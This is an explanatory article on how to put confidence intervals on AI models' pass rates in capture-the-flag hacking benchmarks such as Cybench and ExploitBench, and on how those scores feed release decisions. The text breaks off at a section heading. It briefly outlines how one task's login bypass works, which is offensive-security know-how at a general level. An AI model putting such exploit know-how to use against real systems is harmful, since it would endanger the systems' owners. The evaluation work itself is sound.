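# Confidence intervals for capture-the-flag pass rates: when one AI model can be ranked above another in offensive cybersecurity

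## How models are tested on hacking challenges, and what a pass rate is

Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions are computer security contests in which the organisers build deliberately vulnerable systems and puzzles and hide a secret string, the flag, in each one. A team scores by breaking the system and submitting the flag. AI developers, government institutes and university groups now give language models the same kind of challenge, and treat the percentage a model solves as a measure of how well it can attack computer systems.

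Evaluators then compare the models' pass rates. If one model solves 76% of the challenges and another solves 64%, some of the 12-point gap could be luck rather than skill, because many of these tests contain only 40 or 50 challenges and a model gets a few attempts at each, sometimes just one. Anyone can calculate how much of the gap could be luck, provided it is clear what the evaluators counted.

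### A task and a run

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known in this field, contains 40 CTF tasks from professional-level competitions. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation of flawed programs, and a miscellaneous group. The fastest human team took 2 minutes to solve the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve the hardest.

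One of the 40, called MOTP, gives the solver the address of a small website and a copy of its source code. The site's login page asks for a username and password, then a one-time code. The source code contains the username and password, and a bug in the one-time code check makes it accept the wrong kind of input. A solver who notices both can log in and read the flag. Reading the source code is not enough, because the copy contains a dummy flag and the real one is only on the server. Zhang and colleagues concede that a CTF task typically tests one skill in isolation, while real attacks may chain many flaws together, but they argue that well-chosen tasks are still a fair proxy.

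A run is one attempt by one model at one task, from a fresh start to success or a set limit. A language model by itself only reads and writes text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to act on a computer. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI also has an add-on for security tests, Inspect Cyber, which it uses for tests ranging from CTF tasks to simulated company networks.

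At the start of a run, the harness sets up a virtual computer with security tools installed and sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with a command, the harness executes it and returns the output as text, and the model reads the output and writes its next command. Zhang and colleagues describe this loop as act, execute, update. The update step determines how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see. Their 2024 harness kept the opening instructions and only the last three exchanges. The harness Kassianik and colleagues used kept everything until the conversation reached 90% of the length the model can take in at once, and then condensed it.

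When the model has a candidate flag, it calls a "submit" tool, and the harness compares the string with the stored answer. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions per run and ignored capitalisation. A run scores 1 if a submission matches and 0 otherwise, so a run that nearly reaches the flag scores the same as one that makes no progress.

A run also needs a stopping rule. Often this is a token budget, the most text a model may read and write before the run counts as failed (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhang and colleagues limited their main runs to 15 rounds of the loop, in addition to limiting tokens. Kassianik and colleagues capped spending, at $2.10 per run for most models. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) set a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model thinking plus one use of a tool. They argued that a cap in dollars penalises models whose providers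 charge more, and a cap in hours penalises models whose providers are slow that day. The choice of limit can change the score, as a later section discusses.

### From runs to a pass rate

A model's pass rate is the share of its runs that succeed on each task, averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three runs at each of 39 Cybench tasks, or 117 runs per model. Each task has a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the mean of the 39 scores is the pass rate. Because every task has the same number of runs, this equals total successes divided by total runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 94.1%, or about 110 successful runs.

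Three different counts are in play here, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Tasks are the distinct challenges, 39 in this case.
- Runs are attempts, 117 for each model.
- Models are the rows of the results table.

Repeating runs on the same tasks gives a more precise measure of a model's performance on those tasks, but it adds no new ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave each model three trials in each of two variants of ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. If every task got all six trials, that comes to 246 runs per model on only 41 distinct tasks. Testing more models doesn't add tasks either. Stanford AIMS Lab displays the original Cybench results as a grid of 8 models by 40 tasks. The grid has 320 cells, but each model's pass rate is based on only the 40 in its own row.

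With one run per task, each of Cybench's 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% and GPT-4o scored 12.5%, a difference of two tasks (seven against five). *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) reports 76% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a 50-task benchmark, or 38 tasks against 32.

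Some published "success rates" count a model's best result over several attempts, so they are not pass rates in this sense. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each model three attempts per task and kept the best one. Under the same harness, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%, leaving the two models tied. Best-of-three is a legitimate measure because an attacker can also try again, but it should not be compared with an average.

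One model name can also cover more than one version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were tested on benchmarks under the same name. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April version was much stronger, so people who disagreed about the ranking were sometimes talking about different versions.

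### How large the benchmarks are

Zhang and colleagues list 40 Cybench tasks from four competitions, with 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a public implementation, now has 39 because its maintainers removed MOTP, the login page task described above, in March 2026 over a software licence. Scores from 2024 and scores from the current implementation therefore cover slightly different sets of tasks.

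Shao and colleagues selected the 50 tasks in CTFTiny from the 200 challenges in *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) because running the full set many times cost too much. They used the results of 12 earlier AI set-ups to leave out tasks that were trivial or nearly impossible. A smaller benchmark, Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, contains 13 challenges from Google DeepMind.

ExploitBench isn't a CTF benchmark in the strict sense. Its 41 tasks are known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that executes JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model's job is to turn each one into a working attack. In place of a single pass or fail, Lee and Brumley check 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code up to running code of the attacker's choice. (They call the stages "flags", which has nothing to do with the hidden string of a CTF task.)

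Much larger sets exist, and they also use real vulnerabilities in real software. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 tasks, in which the model mainly has to write an input that triggers a described flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks and also requires the model to find and repair the flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires actual exploits and has 898 tasks, according to Lee and Brumley.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the tasks come from |
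|---|---|---|
| GDM Dangerous Capabilities | 13 | CTF challenges from Google DeepMind |
| Cybench, current Inspect Evals version | 39 | The original set without MOTP |
| Cybench, original | 40 | Four CTF competitions |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Vulnerabilities in the V8 browser engine |
| CTFTiny | 50 | A selection from NYU CTF Bench |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | Seven years of one university's CTF competitions |
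| ExploitGym | 898 | 520 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel, the rest in V8 |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Vulnerabilities in 139 software projects |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Vulnerabilities in 188 software projects |

### What hangs on the rankings

Developers use these scores when deciding who may use a model. Anthropic calls cyber evaluations a critical step in developing and releasing its models, and began them in February 2025 with Cybench's 40 tasks. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few large technology companies in April 2026, citing the risks of broad access.

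OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach that level. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it concluded that Astra had. The evidence included ExploitBench and a new internal set of 20 newer V8 vulnerabilities, which OpenAI added because it worried about contamination (a model's exposure in training to the tasks or their solutions). Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, so OpenAI did not base its decision on benchmarks alone. It then restricted Astra's advanced cyber features, at first, to a small group of testers.

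Governments also publish rankings. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) placed it "significantly below" the latest frontier models in cyber capability and above GLM-5.2, the previous leader among models whose weights anyone can download. The charts show 95% confidence intervals. CAISI explains that Kimi K3's interval for overall capability is wider than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

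The comparison can change what a developer has to do in the European Union. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk, including cyber offence. One condition is that the new model's benchmark scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". A model with this status needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. The chapter calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error but doesn't give a numerical threshold for "negligible". On a 40-task benchmark with one run per task, the smallest possible nonzero difference between two models is 2.5 percentage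 points.

### Standard error, confidence interval and significance

Suppose somebody tosses a coin 40 times and gets 24 heads, or 60%. That 60% is an estimate of the coin's true rate of heads, the share that unlimited tosses would give. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate. Here it is about 8 percentage points (the next section gives the formula).

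A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, in this case roughly 45% to 75%. The 95% means that if a thousand people each tossed the coin 40 times and computed a range in the same way, about 950 of the ranges would contain the true rate.

Statistical significance approaches the same data from the other side. Assume that the coin is fair, and ask how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16. The answer is about 27% of the time, so 24 heads are poor grounds for accusing the coin. By convention researchers call a result significant when this figure falls below 5%, and with 40 tosses that takes 27 heads. (In ordinary English "significantly" just means "by a lot", and readers of evaluation reports should check which sense the writer has in mind.)

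The 24 heads don't show that the coin is fair, either, because the interval also contains 70%, which would make the coin heavily biased. Similarly, when an evaluator finds no significant difference between two models, there may be too little data to detect one. This matters for a rule like the EU code's, under which a finding of "no higher than the reference model" earns an exemption.

A model that solves 24 of 40 tasks has a pass rate of 60%, with a confidence interval about as wide as the one for the coin tosses. The analogy is imperfect because every toss has the same chance of heads, while a model is more likely to solve a two-minute task than a day-long one, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

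If the method were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate for this one coin has a 95% chance of lying between 45% and 75%. Calculating that probability would require a further assumption about how common bent coins are. The interval also does not mean that 95% of future scores will fall between those two numbers.

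NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two pass rates that a confidence interval can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected pass rate on the exact tasks in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected pass rate on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. Their intervals are calculated differently, and an interval for benchmark accuracy can be much too narrow for generalized accuracy.

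A confidence interval covers only the chance variation that its formula takes into account. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of 0% on Cybench after refusing all 117 runs before using any tools. Another 117 runs under the same safeguards would very probably give 0% again, so chance hardly explains the score. Kassianik and colleagues attribute it to a policy filter and do not treat it as evidence of a lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of 117 runs (9.4%), and the other 106 were all refusals.

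## How uncertain a pass rate is when there are only a few dozen tasks

Suppose a model gets one run at each of 40 tasks and solves 28, for a pass rate of 70%. On 40 other tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 25 or 31. The standard error measures how much the pass rate would vary across such sets of tasks.

Let p be the true rate, meaning the model's chance of solving a task picked at random from a very large supply of similar ones. Since every run scores 1 or 0, the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from p, which is p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the number of successes in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a pass rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

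SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator uses the observed pass rate instead. For 28 passes in 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or 7.2 percentage points. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The textbook 95% confidence interval is therefore 70% plus or minus 14.2 points, or about 56% to 84%.

Because n sits under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. For a model that solves 70%:

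| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 | 70% ± 14.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 70% ± 9.0 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 70% ± 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 70% ± 2.8 |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed for an interval of a given width. It was written for researchers who check how well software sorts texts, but the arithmetic is the same for any proportion. At a true rate of 70%, an interval of plus or minus 10 points takes 78 cases, 5 points takes 320, and 2.5 points takes 1,288. Rates closer to 0% or 100% need fewer cases because p(1 − p) is smaller there. At 90%, the same intervals take 40, 145 and 562 cases. A benchmark with 40 tasks, like Cybench, can therefore measure a model's pass rate to within 10 points only if the model solves about nine tasks in ten, or about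 one in ten.

### Where the textbook interval goes wrong

The textbook interval is based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of independent results follows a bell curve more closely as the number of results grows. Forty results are often too few for this approximation, and the size of its error depends on the pass rate.

A model with a true pass rate of 95% has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of solving all 40 tasks. When it does, the evaluator puts p = 1 into the formula, gets a standard error of zero, and reports an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true rate. A 95% interval should miss only 5% of the time, but perfect scores alone would make it miss in about 13% of evaluations of this model.

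Less extreme scores have a milder version of the same fault. When the observed pass rate is above 50%, luck that raises it also shrinks the standard error, so the interval tends to be narrowest when luck has inflated the estimate most. The interval is also symmetric even though possible results near the top of the scale are skewed, so for 38 passes in 40 tasks it runs from 88% to 102%.

Both faults occur in real evaluations. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed textbook intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics test. Some of the intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

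### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes most of this with one change. Instead of computing a single standard error from the observed score, it tests each candidate true rate with the standard error that belongs to that candidate, and keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. With 28 of 40, a true rate of 55% stays in: its standard error is 7.9 points, so the observed 70% is 1.9 standard errors away. A true rate of 54% drops out, at just over 2.0. Solving for the two boundary values gives a formula, with z = 1.96:

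( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed pass rate. For 28 passes in 40 tasks, the interval is 54.6% to 81.9%. Its centre is 68%, slightly closer to 50% than the observed 70%. Adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and then using the textbook formula gives a good approximation, called the Agresti–Coull interval.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the precise probability of each number of successes. For a model that solved 28 of 40 tasks, the interval runs from 53.5% to 83.4%. A model with a true rate of 53.5% would solve 28 or more tasks only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 83.4% would solve 28 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate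 is. In practice the figure is usually well above 95%, so the intervals are wider than they need to be. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that many people regard the exact method as the "gold standard", but that specialists consider it overly conservative unless the sample is quite large.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each possible true rate was before the test. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After S successes in n runs, the updated plausibilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 28 successes in 40 runs, the interval is 54.5% to 81.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. Unlike with an ordinary confidence interval, someone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying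 in this range.

| Tasks solved | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 28 of 40 | 55.8% to 84.2% | 54.6% to 81.9% | 53.5% to 83.4% | 54.5% to 81.9% |
| 38 of 40 | 88.2% to 101.8% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 83.1% to 99.4% | 83.5% to 98.5% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

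*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a model called CWM solved 25% of Cybench's 40 tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. It places CWM within a "narrow range" of 17% to 27% for comparable models. The Wilson interval for 10 tasks out of 40 is 14% to 40%, so the uncertainty in CWM's score alone covers that whole range. Scores this close are weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

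### How often each interval contains the true rate

Researchers can test an interval method by simulating evaluations with a known true pass rate and calculating the share of intervals that contain it. This share is the method's coverage, and it should be about 95% for a 95% interval.

Bowyer and colleagues did this with simulated AI evaluations. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They repeated this five times with fresh random numbers. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at all sizes, and the exact interval was too wide.

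Two other sources give coverage figures relevant to a 40-task benchmark. At 20 observations, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports average coverage of 85.1% for the textbook interval and 95.3% for Wilson. With fewer than 50 observations, Anglin found that the textbook interval often has coverage of about 92.5% when the true rate is between 50% and 70%. At higher rates, its coverage often falls below 90%, and in some cases to 60% or less. Adding a single observation can also make coverage drop sharply.

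Bowyer and colleagues wrote partly in reply to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends the textbook method. This method calculates the standard error using the central limit theorem and gives an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller limits the claim to evaluations with a large number of questions. His examples use benchmarks of 164 to 9,622 questions, and he suggests, based on a planning calculation, that new ones have at least 1,000.

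For 700 successes in 1,000 tasks, the textbook and Wilson intervals agree to within 0.1 percentage points at both ends. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works with thousands of questions. They object to using it on the sets of tens or hundreds that specialists now build because good questions in advanced fields are so expensive to write. They don't name a size at which the method becomes safe, since the answer depends on the pass rate and is hard to know beforehand. Wilson takes no more effort (the free SciPy library computes it from the two counts) and does no worse on large sets, so they see no reason to risk using the textbook method.

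That argument is hard to rebut for one model's pass rate with one run per task, and it applies directly to a CTF benchmark with 40 or 50 tasks. But Miller's method also handles scores between 0 and 1, such as a task's average over repeated runs, while the ordinary Wilson formula needs a single success or failure per task. An evaluator who runs each of 39 tasks three times can't treat the 117 runs as 117 separate tasks in the Wilson formula.

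Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, later tested a longer list of methods on evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo simulated true rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small subsets from the results of large benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. For a single pass rate, Wilson came out at the top together with a Bayesian interval that uses a slightly different prior. (Arawjo is less happy with the method of Bowyer and colleagues for comparing two models on the same tasks, and prefers an older formula there.)

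Both teams also warn against the bootstrap, a popular alternative. It redraws 40 results from the 40 observed ones, with repeats allowed, thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If the model solved every task, every redraw is also a perfect score, so the interval has zero width, just as the textbook one does. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere and strongly advises against them below 100 items.

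The weak point of the Bayesian interval is its prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where the flat prior is wrong, for example because the true rates cluster in one part of the scale. The intervals were too wide when there were very few questions, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. For an evaluator who wants to avoid overclaiming, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

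### Scores of zero and scores of 100%

A model that scores 0 of 40 may still be able to solve some tasks of this kind. If its true pass rate is p, it fails all 40 tasks with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5% and solving for p gives 8.8%, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval. Wilson's formula gives the same limit to one decimal place.

So a model that would break about 9 in every 100 systems of this kind could still score zero on a 40-task test. An attacker who used it on a thousand such systems would break almost 90 of them. Ruling out a true rate above 1% by the same method would take about 370 tasks with no successes.

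A perfect score is uncertain in the same way. Solving all 40 tasks is compatible with any true pass rate from 91.2% upwards, so the true rates of two models that both score 100% may differ by several percentage points. In a safety assessment, misreading a zero is usually more dangerous than misreading a perfect score, because an evaluator may take the zero as a reason to leave out safeguards.

### Tasks from the same competition

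All the intervals so far treat the 40 tasks as independent draws, but Cybench's tasks came from only four competitions. (*HackWorld* (2025), a benchmark that reuses some of them, lists five events because it counts the 2022 and 2023 editions of SekaiCTF separately.) Tasks from one competition share organisers and often authors, who have favourite tricks and their own idea of what counts as hard. If many people published solutions to one competition, a model may have trained on all of them. For reasons like these, a model that solves one task from a competition is a little more likely to solve another from it.

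The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is the share of all the variation in results that lies between competitions rather than within them. At ρ = 0 the competition makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 all tasks from a competition succeed or fail together. Suppose each competition supplies m tasks. Every pair of tasks from the same competition adds some shared variation to the average, and summing over the pairs multiplies the variance of the pass rate by

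1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is called the design effect, a term from survey research, where interviewers visit several households in one neighbourhood. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 10 tasks per competition and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 40 tasks give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval around a 70% score widens from plus or minus 14 points to almost 20.

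Cybench's four competitions have 17, 12, 9 and 2 tasks. Larger competitions contain more pairs of tasks, so counting the pairs exactly gives a slightly higher design effect of 2.2 and an effective sample size of 18 tasks.

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks outside security. It was 0.74 on one of them, GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which many questions are variants of one template with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, so two systems could differ by 10 points by chance.

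The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects and a ρ of only 0.037. Qiu used existing results for 129 AI systems to simulate evaluations of 40 tasks. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two projects made the score's standard deviation 1.25 times as large as drawing all 40 at random from the full 500, so the 40 tasks gave only as much precision as about 26 randomly drawn ones. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight projects made the score vary slightly less than a random draw did, because the mix of projects varied less.

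| Value of ρ | Design effect with 4 × 10 tasks | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.037 (Qiu's software projects) | 1.3 | 30 |
| 0.1 (assumed above) | 1.9 | 21 |
| 0.74 (Qiu's mathematics templates) | 7.7 | 5 |

CTF tasks from one competition are separate puzzles, often in different categories, so they probably resemble tasks from one software project more than variants of one template. This is a guess about Cybench. The value of ρ also varies by model, and mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073 across the systems in Qiu's data. Some of it reflects task difficulty, since the typical ρ on SWE-bench fell from 0.034 to 0.012 when Qiu adjusted for difficulty. If one CTF competition is harder than another, a benchmark can reduce the problem by fixing the mix of easy and hard tasks.

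### Why four competitions are too few to correct for

Standard corrections for grouped data work when there are many groups. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error, so an interval calculated without it would have been much too narrow.

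The correction estimates the variation between groups from the groups in the data. 588 passages provide plenty of data for this, but four competitions provide only four averages, which can easily look more alike by chance than competitions in general are. The method fails with a single group, because the deviations from the overall average sum to zero by definition, which makes the clustered standard error exactly zero. NYU CTF Bench is close to this case because, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), all 200 of its tasks come from one competition series, CSAW, between 2017 and 2023. An evaluator could treat each year as a group, but still couldn't estimate from those tasks how much a model's results would change on a different series.

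Resampling whole competitions has the same weakness. Redrawing four competitions with repeats gives only 35 different combinations, all drawn from the same four. Qiu tested this on SWE-bench with 40 tasks, 10 from each of four projects, the same structure as the Cybench example. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 82% of the time. That fell to 53% with two projects and to zero with one.

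Bowyer and colleagues also tested grouped questions. In their simulations, neither the textbook interval nor Miller's clustered version reached its stated coverage on small sets. Only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate did. But that model's prior also covers how much groups differ, and with four groups the interval would depend heavily on that prior.

Anglin offers a correction for data with few groups. It divides the number of tasks by the design effect, reduces the result further because a handful of groups gives a poor estimate of the variation between them, and puts the final number into the Wilson formula. In simulations with 5 to 50 groups, coverage stayed close to 95%. For 28 of 40 tasks solved, with four equal competitions and ρ = 0.1, the method gives an effective size of about 8 tasks and an interval of 37% to 90%. Four groups is just below the range that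 Anglin tested, so those figures are a rough guide. An interval that wide gives almost no information about how the model would do in other competitions, but data from four competitions may not support a much more precise estimate.

Qiu instead estimates ρ from data outside the evaluation. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary nearly as well as the results of ten. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect then brought coverage back to 94% or 95%. The method would transfer to CTF benchmarks if developers published results for each task. But Cybench has only four competitions from which to estimate ρ, compared with SWE-bench's 12 projects, and running more models on it doesn't add competitions. Until someone measures ρ across more competitions, evaluators can compute the interval for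 several plausible values of ρ and show how much the conclusion changes.

### Tasks that every model solves

A benchmark can also become effectively smaller when its tasks are too easy. When two models are tested on the same tasks, the gap between their pass rates comes entirely from the tasks on which their results differ. Tasks that both models solve or both fail contribute nothing to the gap.

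Suppose two models take 40 tasks with one run each. Both solve 25, both fail 5, the first alone solves 7, and the second alone solves 3. The gap is 4 tasks, or 10 points, and its standard error (from a formula that a later section explains) is 7.7 points. The gap is therefore 1.3 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. If the benchmark also included 60 easy tasks that both models solve, the gap over all 100 tasks would be 4 points and the standard error 3.1, so the gap would still be 1.3 standard errors. The easy tasks would raise both models' scores and narrow their individual intervals without adding evidence about which model is better.

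Cybench is now close to this point for the strongest models. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed only about 7 of its 117 runs. Those failures involve at most seven tasks, so it succeeded every time on at least 32 of the 39. Under the same conditions, even a much more capable model could beat it by at most about 6 percentage points. Those 32 tasks still have some use for comparing weaker models, which may fail some of them. Leaving out trivial and nearly impossible challenges, as Shao and colleagues did for CTFTiny, loses little precision when comparing the kind of models they had in mind. But as models improve, more of the remaining tasks become trivial, and the number that can separate two leading models falls well below the benchmark's stated total.

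## Why the same model scores differently from one run to the next

If a model takes the same 40 tasks twice under the same harness, the two pass rates will usually differ. When each task gets one run, the standard error in the previous section already includes this variation, so adding it again would count it twice. Run-to-run variation has different causes from the error due to the choice of tasks, and repeating the runs averages out the variation without reducing that error.

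### Sampled text and early choices

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, at lower temperatures it favours the more likely tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one.

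A different token in a short answer often changes only the wording. But a CTF run can take dozens of commands, each dependent on all the text before it, so a small early difference can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured where two runs of the same model on the same software-repair task first diverge. For the model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median was the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run.

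One example is a task that adds a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then produced a plan to search for the class, while the second produced a plan to check the source code. As a result, the first run began by searching inside one file and the second by searching a whole directory. The first run put its new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second found the right place and passed.

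Something similar can happen with MOTP, the Cybench task with the faulty login page. A run may find the bug quickly if it starts with the source code, but may use up its budget if it starts by guessing one-time codes.

On security tasks, the programs a model writes as it works are another source of noise. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a program to send a target many test inputs. The program crashes because of its own bug, and the model attributes the crash to the target. A benchmark that only checks for a crash could wrongly give this run credit. On a CTF task the harness checks the flag, so the mistake mostly wastes time and tokens.

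### Tool timing and environment faults

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable servers, rate limits, retry rules and timeouts as causes. In the paper's tests, a query that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a busy server could make an otherwise correct run count as a failure.

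Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how often infrastructure errors caused failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When the test system shut down any container (an isolated virtual computer) that exceeded its resource allowance even briefly, 5.8% of tasks failed because of these errors. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the allowance and 0.5% with no cap. Tripling the allowance didn't change the pass rate by more than chance would, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway.

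Removing the cap raised the pass rate by 6 points over the strict setting. More runs would not average out this gap, because it comes from a difference between the two set-ups. A later section covers such differences. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure the effect.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

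The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draw. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a machine keeps four digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

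A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers for every token. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The probabilities then come out slightly different, and if the two most likely tokens are nearly equal, the model may output the other one. Bjarnason and colleagues also name parallel processing and hardware-specific optimisations as causes. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) adds load balancing, which spreads requests over different machines, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits.

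In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting the temperature to 0 delayed the divergence between runs but did not prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which runs first differed moved from the fifth token to the 56th, still very early in a long run. Pass rates did not become steadier, and for Qwen3-32B on one harness their standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The two Paginator runs were both at temperature 0.

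The temperature setting can also change the model's underlying pass rate. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose 0 to make runs repeatable would have underrated the model by 11 percentage points and still had noisy scores.

Tighter control of the environment helps make results repeatable. *ContractBench* (2026) combines temperature 0 with a simulated clock and fixed seeds (starting values that make a random number generator repeat the same sequence). Across 25 models, 86.6% of the 733 model–task pairs gave the same result every time. Most of the rest involved tasks where timing matters. CTF tasks that run against a live server on a real clock are harder to control this way.

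### How far scores move

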